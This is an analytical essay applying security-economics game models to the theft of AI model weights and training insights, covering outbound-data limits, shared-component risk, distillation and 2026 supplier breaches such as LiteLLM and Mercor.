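In 1993, the economist Richard Cornes described this middle ground between weakest link and total effort, now called "weaker link". Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define it as a rule under which the smallest contribution has the greatest effect at the margin, the second smallest the next greatest, and so on. One of their examples is protection against viruses on a computer network. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, applies the same rule to neighbouring regions trying to keep out foreign plants and animals. The rule also fits the ten holders, since a unit of effort does about twelve times as much at the weak holder as at a strong one.

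Cornes and Hartley study a family of rules based on Cornes's paper. In its simplest form, the level of protection is

G = (∑ aᵢgᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where gᵢ is party *i*'s effort, aᵢ is how much that party counts, and ∑ means adding up the terms for all the parties. When r is 1, the formula simply adds the efforts, each multiplied by its aᵢ. As r falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest effort. Take two parties that count for a half each, with efforts of 1 and 4, and set r at −1. The level of protection is then 1.6. One more unit of effort from the less careful party raises it to 2.67, while one more from the other raises it only to 1.67.

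Classifying a problem as weaker-link does not determine whether anyone will free ride. Arce and Sandler give an example in which two players can each contribute zero, one or two units at a cost of 2 per unit, with strongly diminishing returns to further contributions. In equilibrium, one player contributes one unit and has a net payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and has a net payoff of 3. Each would have a net payoff of 4 if both contributed two units.

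Incentives are different when several holders have independent copies of the weights, because one holder's care cannot replace another's. Protecting one copy is worth less when thieves will probably get the weights elsewhere, so a careless holder gives the others a reason to do less. For example, if one holder's risk of theft rises from 2% to 20%, removing a percentage point of risk at any other holder becomes 18% less valuable.

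### A limit on outgoing data

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre, one of RAND's SL4 measures, adds a layer of protection around a copy of the weights. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets only 20 gigabytes leave each day, a thief would need 100 days to remove them, even if the lab sent out nothing else. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues explain in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that such a limit works even against an adversary with full control of the chips, because the data still have to pass through the restricted connection.

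The delay is useful only if the lab notices the theft in time. If the lab had a 2% chance each day of discovering and stopping the thief, a transfer lasting 100 days would succeed 13% of the time, compared with 98% for a transfer lasting one day. If nobody were watching, the thief would always succeed. If an intruder would stay hidden for two years on average, with the same chance of discovery each day, the 100-day transfer would succeed 87% of the time. The limit and the monitoring are both layers of protection, but their benefits don't simply add up, because each achieves little without the other.

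However, theft on this scale may be easier to notice than an ordinary intrusion. Redwood Research observes that the thief would have to control a substantial share of the data leaving the servers. A thief who used the whole allowance would also cut off the lab's customers, a point raised in the online discussion *Wouldn’t someone notice if 100% of requests to OpenAI failed*.

Customers are also the main obstacle to a strict limit, because the lab has to send them their answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, and a limit that high would let a thief remove the 2-terabyte model in two days. A reader commenting on *text compression can help secure model weights* put both the weights of a frontier model and the daily output of one data centre at between 1 and 10 terabytes. These rough estimates suggest that a limit of 20 gigabytes a day is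 realistic for an isolated research cluster but far too low for a busy customer-facing service.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, applies the limit to isolated zones that contain the weights. It calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the limit still works if an attacker bypasses the other defences. The draft acknowledges that this depends on the model being substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave the zone. To keep those outputs small, a lab could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine results before sending them out.

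Customer services need other methods. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights usually do, and setting stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines limits with checks on outgoing messages and a requirement that each match an incoming request. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data left its systems, which also improved its ability to detect attacks.

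None of this protects a copy held elsewhere. If another organisation held the same 2 terabytes and could send out a gigabyte a second, a thief there would need about 33 minutes to transfer the whole copy. Hoepman's reasoning applies to the limit and the monitoring at the first site, but not to protecting the second.

### Components that every holder uses

Some components are part of every holder's defences. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections. Altering firmware, the software built into a chip, could have the same effect. A flaw in a software library can spread just as widely. In July 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which helps to run programs in separate compartments on NVIDIA chips. The flaw could let a malicious program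 break out of its compartment. The Atlantic Council notes that such flaws affect customers whichever cloud provider they use.

A shared component sets a minimum for the overall risk. If the ten holders at 2% also use the same chip, and attackers have a 5% chance each year of finding a flaw in it that exposes the weights, the chance of at least one theft rises from 18% to 22%. Even if all ten holders eliminated their own risks, the 5% would remain. Such a flaw could also expose the models of several competing labs in the same week, which separate break-ins are unlikely to do.

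Layers of protection work better when they come from different suppliers. For connections between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different companies. If each device has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that attackers can use, and the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both devices have one. Two identical devices could share a flaw, in which case the second would add nothing. The draft leaves open whether even this arrangement could protect long-distance connections against states. The government guidance it builds on also cautions that variety makes systems more complex and could lead to mistakes.

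When several holders have copies of the same weights, using different chips can raise the risk that the weights are exposed. Suppose half the holders use one chip and half use another, and each chip has an independent 5% risk of a flaw that exposes the weights. The chance that at least one chip has such a flaw is almost 10%, compared with 5% if everyone used the same chip. But mixing suppliers makes it less likely that a single flaw will expose every lab's models at once, so a lab guarding one model and a government worried about the whole industry could reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

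Holders have little control over a shared component, so its security depends largely on its maker. Outsiders can help by looking for flaws. This work is close to best shot, because one team's discovery, such as Wiz's, can lead to a fix for everyone. Each holder may therefore be tempted to leave the search to others. The Atlantic Council found no systematic process for checking whether a flaw discovered at one cloud provider also exists at others.

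### Algorithmic insights

A competitor could also steal the knowledge that went into a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to extend RAND's 2024 framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. A lab can keep its weights as a single file on guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Their report lists 44 attack methods. Six are new, including watching someone's screen and coaxing information out of an employee.

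A limit on outgoing data is nearly useless for protecting insights, because some of the most valuable ones are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Keeping weights off laptops, as SL2 requires, removes a whole group of attacks, but the report considers the same complete isolation extremely difficult for insights, and perhaps impossible.

In the terms used for weights, everyone who understands an insight is a holder. If 200 employees know a technique and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. Suppose the lab splits the technique into four parts, each known by 50 people. The four parts act as layers because an attacker needs all of them, whereas the 200 employees were alternatives because any one was enough. Each part has a 22%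 chance of leaking in a year, but the chance that all four leak is only 0.24% if the leaks are independent. The gain is smaller if a single part is valuable by itself, and compartmentalisation can hinder researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

Weights are therefore easier to protect than insights, but a thief can benefit from them sooner. Turning a stolen insight into a model takes data and skilled engineers as well as computing power, though the insight may then improve several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a lab could reasonably protect weights and insights to different levels. They also note that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so protecting weights poorly can also expose some of the insights.

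### Training clusters and rented hardware

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), weights are more exposed during inference, when a lab uses a finished model to answer customers, than during training. During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. For inference, labs place identical copies of the finished weights on rented chips in many data centres, where they remain in memory for long periods. An attacker can therefore collect pieces of the same file over time and put them together.

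Renting also exposes the weights to more potential attackers. Jain and colleagues consider attacks from another customer's machine on the same network, from another chip on the same high-speed connections, and by someone with physical access to the servers. A lab that controls all the software running its model may still be unable to check who else shares the network or has access to the servers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, but any machine involved that doesn't support it breaks the protection. Jain and colleagues say it also slows responses by about 10% to 20%, and that most inference runs without it.

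One proposed defense scrambles the arrangement of the weights in a chip's memory, so that a thief who copies the raw contents cannot easily reassemble the model. This adds a layer of protection around each copy, but it does not stop an attacker who takes over the lab's own serving software. It aims to make theft more expensive, not impossible.

If a lab trained a model in two independent clusters, each with a 2% risk of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 4%. If it served the model from twenty independent sites with the same risk each, the chance would be 33%. These figures probably understate the risk from training, because they leave out forgotten checkpoints, and may also understate the risk from inference, because the sites are unlikely to be equally careful. The Atlantic Council warns that newer cloud companies specialising in AI may lack the mature security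 operations of the largest providers, and that customers may put quick access ahead of security because AI chips are scarce.

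## Attackers who choose and change their targets

Unlike the sea, which floods Anarchia over its lowest dyke, a thief who wants model weights can compare defences before attacking, then put more effort into a well-guarded target or go elsewhere. A lab's spending on security can therefore prevent a theft or move it to somebody else.

### When the attacker gives up

Varian ends his paper on free riding with a brief model of one defender and one attacker. The defender makes an effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system stays secure. The attacker makes an effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if security fails. The probability of staying secure depends on net effort, x − y. The expected payoffs are

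Defender: P(x − y) × v − cx

Attacker: [1 − P(x − y)] × w − dy

Each side weighs the benefit of a little more effort against its cost. For the defender, the two are equal when an extra unit of net effort changes P by c/v, and for the attacker, when it changes P by d/w. Both conditions can hold at once only if c/v equals d/w, so otherwise one side's effort ends up at a limit. Varian concludes that if c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to keep the attacker from trying. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep the defender there.

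This result holds for small attacks but not for large ones. The lab from the earlier examples gains 20 from keeping its weights safe, pays 1 per unit of effort and, working alone, makes an effort of 3.00, which leaves a 5% chance of theft. Suppose the weights are worth 10 to an attacker, who also pays 1 per unit. The lab has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, 0.05 against 0.1, so by Varian's rule the attacker should stay away. One unit of attack would indeed lose more than it gains, because it costs 1 and raises the chance of theft only to 14%, which is worth 0.86 to the attacker. But three units would cancel out the lab's whole effort and make theft certain, a gain of 9.5 for a cost of 3.

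The problem arises because Varian assumes that each additional unit of effort helps the defender less than the one before. This implies that each additional unit of attack does more damage than the one before, so an attacker does best by either not attacking or attacking heavily. The moderate attack in Varian's second case would be close to the attacker's worst choice.

Comparing the ratios still shows whether a small attack would be profitable. An attacker limited to one unit of effort would not attack this lab, but one capable of two units would gain 3.2 at a cost of 2. To deter an attacker with plenty of resources, the lab has to make the whole theft cost more than the weights are worth. If there are several possible attackers, this has to hold for the one with the most to gain relative to the cost.

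### Waiting to see where the attack comes

A lab can be attacked in many ways and may not know which is easiest. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender in this position. The defender knows what it would cost to block each possible attack but has only a rough idea of what each would cost the attacker, who knows the true costs. In each round, the defender chooses which attacks to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest one still open, provided it is profitable.

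Card fraudsters in Britain changed targets when banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud in purchases made without a physical card rose sharply. The banks had correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards to fall within the UK, but they had not foreseen how quickly the criminals would switch.

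Böhme and Moore calculate the best strategy for defending an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. They compare a defender who has to choose every defence at the start with one who can add more after seeing an attack.

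| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if all must come at the start | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With slight uncertainty, the defender who can wait blocks fewer attacks at first and suffers more of them, but wastes less money on defences that attackers would never have tested. The return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. With high uncertainty, the defender who can't wait gives up on defence, because any given defence is too likely to be in the wrong place. Waiting is less attractive if defences need a large initial investment. At moderate uncertainty, these costs lead the defender to block more attacks from the start.

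Even a defender who bears the whole loss can thus have a rational reason to under-invest. Varian's supplier spends too little because most of the benefit goes to the lab, whereas Böhme and Moore's defender holds back only to learn where spending will help most. They note that their model leaves out costs to other people, which could justify public intervention.

Their reasoning depends on losses being small and repeatable. It assumes that each successful attack costs the defender 2.5% of the asset's value, leaving the rest to protect. A thief who copies all of a lab's weights needs to succeed only once, and fixing the vulnerability afterward does not get the weights back.

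Suppose a lab has ten entrances and attackers can get through exactly one, but the lab doesn't know which. Securing an entrance costs 4, so securing all ten costs 40. If the lab waits, it suffers one attack and then pays 4 to secure that entrance. Waiting is cheaper if the attack costs less than 36. A bank that would lose 5 to a fraudster should wait, while a lab that would lose 100 if its weights leaked should secure all ten entrances now.

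But a lab may still not protect itself against an irreversible loss. If there were 30 possible entrances, securing one would lower the lab's expected loss by 100/30, or about 3.3, which is less than the cost of 4. The lab would therefore secure none, like the highly uncertain defender who can't wait. It would gain more from learning where the weakness is than from securing an entrance at random.

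A lab can get some of that information without losing its weights. It can hire people to attack its systems, study breaches at other companies, or catch intruders before they get the weights out. Developers can also learn while building a system. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this possibility to Böhme and Moore's model. It treats early work on secure software as an investment that reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs.

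Waiting also makes more sense over several generations of models. If thieves take one model and the lab discovers how, it can protect the next. But Böhme and Moore's defender sees every attack, and a lab may not notice a theft for years. Until it does, it learns nothing from the loss, and the thief can take the next model by the same route.

### The weakest-target game

In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags (2009) call defenders "tightly coupled" if a breach of one harms them all and "loosely coupled" if the consequences can differ. They count independent defenders of a common secret as tightly coupled, a description that fits organisations holding copies of the same lab's weights. Rival labs that each guard a different model are loosely coupled in terms of their own losses.

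Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), introduced a game for loosely coupled defenders, the weakest-target game. The attacker always hits whoever has the least protection, and everyone else escapes. Each player can spend money in two ways. Protection, such as a firewall, makes a loss less likely. Self-insurance, such as a backup, makes the loss smaller if it happens. If player *i* chooses a protection level eᵢ and an insurance level sᵢ, both between 0 and 1, its expected payoff is

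M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − beᵢ − csᵢ

where M is its initial wealth, p the probability of an attack, L the loss, and b and c the costs of full protection and full insurance. H is 0 for the least protected player and 1 for everyone else. Players who tie for last place are all hit.

This game has an equilibrium in which players choose their level of protection at random, so that rivals can't predict the level they need to beat. It has no equilibrium in which every player settles on a fixed level, because the least protected player can escape attack by moving slightly ahead of the next one, who then has the same reason to move. Nobody wants to be far ahead either, because protection beyond a slight lead is wasted.

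Suppose an attack would cost an uninsured player 10 on average, full insurance costs 4 and full protection costs 5. No player spends more than 4 on protection, because full insurance costs only that much. With two players, each buys insurance 60% of the time. With ten, each does so only about 10% of the time, and otherwise buys some protection and bets that somebody else has less. In both cases, each player's expected cost in equilibrium is 4, the same as the price of full insurance, so ten players bear a total expected cost of 40.

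A central planner could manage with little more than 4. One player would buy insurance but no protection, and the other nine would protect themselves just enough to be harder targets than that player. Grossklags and colleagues also suggest using a honeypot, a decoy system that exists only to attract attackers, so that no real player has to be the victim.

In a second version of the game, the least protected player's own protection can stop the attack, so full protection works for everybody. If full protection costs no more than insurance, the only equilibrium with fixed choices is for all players to protect themselves fully. At a cost of 3 each, ten players would spend 30 and suffer no losses. The planner would still prefer to leave one insured player open to attack, at a cost of 4, unless protecting everyone cost less than insuring one.

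The planner's solution does not work for weights because it relies on insurance that removes the victim's whole loss, and a lab has no such insurance. A backup does not help, since the lab still has its own copy after a theft. A lab with a stronger model nearly ready would lose fewer customers if thieves took the current one, but this would not protect anyone harmed by the stolen model. A decoy would work better because it needs no real victim, though false weights would delay a thief only until someone tried to run them.

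### Rival labs as links and as targets

Suppose three labs have models that are near substitutes, so an attacker values the weights from any one of them at 20. Stealing the weights costs the attacker 10 at lab A, 12 at lab B and 30 at lab C. These numbers are invented, and applying the weakest-target game to rival labs is an inference.

The attacker steals from A and comes out 10 ahead. If A raises the cost of theft to 15, the attacker steals from B instead and comes out 8 ahead. A avoids the theft, but the attacker still gets the capability. For the rest of the world, A's spending has only made the theft more expensive by 2.

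To deter the attacker, A and B must both raise the cost of theft to 20, where it stops being profitable. If each unit of spending raises that cost by one unit, A has to spend 10 and B 8, for a total of 18. C is already 10 above the necessary level, but this surplus protects nobody else. The same 10 spent at A would bring A up to 20, though C has no reason to pay for it. If a fourth lab appeared with a theft cost of 5, deterrence would require another 15, and until somebody spent it, the original 18 would not prevent a theft.

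An attacker who wants a capability that several labs have can steal it from whichever lab is easiest to rob, so society's protection depends on the least secure lab. An individual lab, however, can protect itself by being a little harder to rob than the others, because attackers can go after them instead.

Rivalry between the labs can produce enough security by accident. If being robbed would cost A or B 12, each would pay up to 12 to avoid being the easiest target, and they would keep overtaking each other until both reached 20 and the thief gave up. If a theft would cost A only 6, A would never go beyond 16, and theft would still be profitable whatever B did. Competitive pressure to cut security spending would lower A's limit further.

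Criminals move between organisations in this way. Böhme and Moore describe how people who control networks of hijacked computers concentrate on the most irresponsible internet providers, moving to others only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. Those criminals don't much care whose computers they use, whereas a state might want one particular lab's model. If C's weights were worth 45 to that state, it would make a profit of 15 from robbing C, compared with 10 from robbing A, so it would target C, the best-protected lab.

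An attacker might also steal from several labs. In Fultz and Grossklags's model, an attacker chooses how many defenders to hit and risks being caught and fined each time. In tightly coupled networks, the attacker hits either everyone or no one, because the gains grow in proportion to the number of targets while the expected fine levels off. If each target brings in 4, each attack carries a 10% risk of capture, and the fine is 50, then one attack is not worthwhile because its expected fine is 5, but ten attacks bring in 40 with an expected fine of only 33. If models are near substitutes, however, the second set of stolen weights is worth much less than the first, so a weight thief has less reason to attack another lab. A fine may also do little to deter a state.

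### When more protection is too much

Defenders can also spend too much in other models with several defenders. In the simplest version of the model in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each defender guards one target and chooses the probability of protecting it. The attacker sees these probabilities and hits the least protected target. A defender with any probability below 100% can escape attack by raising it slightly, so the defenders keep raising their probabilities in response to each other. If a target is worth at least as much as its protection costs, the only equilibrium is for every defender to protect with certainty.

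If ten targets are worth 20 each and protecting each one costs 5, the defenders spend 50 in total to protect them all. The attacker hits only one target, so the defenders would together lose only 20 if they protected none. Each defender's protection diverts the attack to someone else, who then spends more to divert it back.

Whether this is excessive for weights depends on whose losses count. Suppose the ten targets are rival labs, and a theft costs the victim 20 and does 100 worth of harm to outsiders. Protecting all ten for 50 is then better than losing 120, and the labs would do it anyway. The finding of over-protection therefore applies mainly to money that diverts a theft without preventing it, such as the 5 that A spent to send the thief to B.

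Lou and colleagues also simulate networks in which damage can spread from one target to its neighbours, including parts of real power grids. Defenders tend to over-invest when damage rarely spreads, but they can badly under-invest when it spreads easily, because diverting an attacker to a neighbour gains them little if the damage spreads back. In several of the networks, security was worst when control was divided among a moderate number of defenders, and close to the optimum when every target had its own defender.

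Damage could spread between labs if an intruder used one lab's systems to reach another's, or if a stolen model took customers from every lab. Suppose a theft from A or B costs the victim 12 and the other lab 9. Diverting the thief to the other lab then saves either one only 3, so A would not pay 10 to reach 20 by itself, and B would not pay 8. Yet if both were already at 20, neither would drop back, because that would save A 10 or B 8 but lose it 12. Labs that share enough of each other's losses therefore stop trying to outdo one another and face a coordination problem, as in the weakest-link game.

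### Distillation and open-weight models

Stolen weights are worth 20 to an attacker only if the attacker has no cheaper way to get a similar model. The attacker could instead distil a lab's model, by training another model on its answers, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation in September 2026. They allege that six named Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider this the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes training a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way. Anthropic had disclosed earlier that three of the companies used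 over 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, an online policy journal.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025. The labs' own disclosures do support the general pattern.

An attacker who can get a model worth 12 through distillation gains only 8 more by stealing one worth 20. Even at A, the theft costs 10, so it is no longer worthwhile. A free open-weight model worth 12 would have the same effect. The two alternatives overlap, since DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are open-weight models and the agencies say they were trained partly on distilled data.

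Making distillation harder could therefore make theft more attractive. The agencies recommend that labs look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with cloud providers and other intermediaries. If these measures reduced the value of a distilled model from 12 to 5, stolen weights would be worth 15 more than a distilled model, and stealing from either A or B would be worthwhile again. Labs would then have to spend another 8 on protecting weights to restore deterrence. This is a reason to strengthen both defences together, not to leave distillation alone. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's plans would worry Chinese labs much.

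Distillers already switch targets when someone blocks them. The agencies describe software that automatically moves requests to another route, and operations that are spread over many providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. They also say the companies try to copy the best features of each American model. A company that wants something different from each lab has a reason to attack more than one, which counts against treating the labs' models as near substitutes.

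Distillation and open-weight models do not reduce the value of all weights equally. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so the weights of an unreleased model may keep most of their value to a thief. Stolen weights could even be worth more to a company that already practises distillation, because it has the staff and computers to use them and could generate as much training data as it liked without an account for the lab to block.

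## What the 2026 vendor breaches show

These models can be compared with several incidents in 2026, all of which involved suppliers to AI labs. None was a confirmed theft of weights, but they show how one organisation's mistakes can expose others, and how much of the damage falls on the organisation at fault. The choice of rule in the table's last column is an inference.

| Incident | What it exposed | Whose effort fell short | Who bore the loss | Closest rule |
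|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March and October | Credentials | LiteLLM's, and that of users who installed the update unchecked | Mostly users | Best shot, for each user |
| Mercor, March | Personal data, and reportedly labs' training data | LiteLLM's and probably Mercor's | Mercor's contractors, Mercor and perhaps the labs | Weakest link among everyone with the same data |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | An interface | A contractor's, and perhaps Anthropic's | Mainly Anthropic | Weakest link among everyone with access |
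| Irregular's tests, summer | Computer systems belonging to outsiders | Irregular's, and perhaps the labs' | Those outsiders | None of the three, because it was a single point of failure |

### The malicious LiteLLM updates

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects programs to many companies' AI models. Programmers download it 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, a public site that distributes Python software. The versions stayed there for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

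Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explained in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release system, which the attackers had already compromised. They listed three lapses of their own. The system did not require a fixed, verified version of Trivy. It also ran every stage of a release in one shared environment, so the scanner could read secrets intended for other stages. The third lapse was that those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. Any one of the three missing precautions might have stopped the attack or made it harder.

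Users could also protect themselves. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM as saying that customers who ran its official packaged version were not affected, because that version specifies exactly which software to install. Using fewer libraries can also help users avoid such attacks. In May, attackers published a malicious version of a library from the French lab Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) reported that this attack did not affect it because its software contacts Mistral's service directly, without that library.

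A user therefore lost credentials only if both LiteLLM and the user had left a security gap. For any one user, this is close to a best-shot problem, because enough care by either party would have prevented the loss. Best-shot problems encourage free riding, and many users evidently relied on LiteLLM to do the checking, as LiteLLM had relied on the makers of Trivy.

LiteLLM could have done the work more efficiently, because a single fix there protects every user, but it bears only part of the loss from an attack. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the March versions might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Suppose, with invented costs, that each of 2,500 organisations loses $10,000 from such an attack and LiteLLM itself loses $1 million. A $200,000 improvement to the release system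 would be worthwhile for everyone together if it lowered the chance of an attack by 0.8 percentage points, but to be worthwhile for LiteLLM alone, it would have to lower that chance by 20 points.

LiteLLM improved its security after March. It replaced its keys, began separating the stages of its release system and planned to sign each release so that users could verify where it came from. On 21 October, an attacker nevertheless published another malicious version, using a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The company had removed the file containing the key but had not revoked the key. Signing could not have warned users this time, because LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

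This sequence resembles Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link, in which a defender closes one route after an attack and the next attacker uses another. It also suggests that some criminals want access to AI models. Within about four and a half hours of the October upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models the accounts could use. Criminals who do this run models at the victim's expense, so they have no need to steal the weights.

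### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to help labs train their models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The company was using LiteLLM in March, and the malicious update led to a breach. The Next Web and a lawsuit against Mercor date the update to 27 March, but LiteLLM's timeline dates it to 24 March.

Mercor confirmed little at first. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) quoted its statement that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. Mercor also said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. It later acknowledged in a notice on its website that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach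 exposed client information*.

An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

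The samples are reasonable evidence that someone took data from Mercor, but they don't establish how much. The Next Web presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), published two days later, says Mercor had not validated the claim. It is also unclear who carried out the theft. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the evidence points to TeamPCP despite Lapsus$'s claims, and security researchers believe the two groups were working together.

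The labs were most concerned about their training methods. Wired reported that the stolen files might reveal how Mercor's customers select data, label it and use it to train models. Mercor has not confirmed this, and none of these accounts mentions model weights.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. It said the breach had not affected its users' data, Benzinga reported in *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. Anthropic was also reviewing its possible exposure, according to GRC Report.

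The people Mercor had recruited may have lost the most, though they had no say in its security. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. In another case, according to SC Media, contractors accuse Mercor of negligence and describe a group of at least 100 people. Both figures come from the plaintiffs, and their allegations are not findings that Mercor was careless.

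Mercor lost an important customer, but the damage to its business may have been limited. By July it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the valuation might have been higher without the breach. Even so, Mercor looks more like the supplier with a stake of 2 in Varian's model than the lab with a stake of 20.

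Meta's pause gave suppliers more reason to prevent breaches, because a breach may lose them customers. But a pause hurts the lab that imposes it, while the supplier's other customers also benefit from the extra care, so each lab would prefer that another lab impose it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to continue, but a supplier that loses one of its four customers has less to fear than one that loses all four. Labs could instead agree on penalties in their contracts with suppliers, before any breach occurs.

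The weakest-link description fits training data well. If OpenAI and Mercor both have the same confidential instructions for training a model, a thief can get them from either company, and stronger security at OpenAI doesn't protect Mercor's copy. The description doesn't fit model weights, because a data contractor normally has no copy of them and no credentials that lead to one. The Mercor breach could have been as large as Lapsus$ claimed without bringing the thieves any closer to a model's weights.

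The breach may also have exposed several rival labs' methods at once, because the labs used the same contractor. A lab has little reason to consider this shared risk when choosing a contractor, since it doesn't bear its rivals' losses.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's login

On 7 April, two weeks after the first LiteLLM attack, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and gave access to some large technology companies and about 40 other organisations. A small group in a private chat channel began using the model the same day.

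Bloomberg first reported the incident on 21 April. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and worked out the model's web address. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking, and claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

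Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the group's access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

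Some accounts connect this incident to Mercor. SiliconANGLE says the group found the model by combining the contractor's credentials with details from the Mercor breach. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says the leaked data revealed something about Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the address. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg, so they are not independent confirmations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which summarizes the same report, does not mention Mercor and says only that the group was familiar with how Anthropic writes its addresses.

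The link to Mercor is plausible, and the timing fits, but it depends on Bloomberg's unnamed source and on documents that Bloomberg has seen. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group could use the model but not of where it learned the address. People who spend their time looking for unreleased models might have guessed the address without the Mercor data.

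If the link is real, a breach at one supplier would have removed a layer of protection at another. A user needed both a valid login and the right address, although an address that outsiders can guess is a very weak layer. Calculations that treat suppliers' risks as independent, as in the example of the ten holders, leave out the possibility that a breach at one supplier weakens protection at another.

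Protection was close to a weakest-link problem among the people with legitimate access, since any one of them could let outsiders in. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 3,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance of sharing their access, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%, compared with 26% for 300 people.

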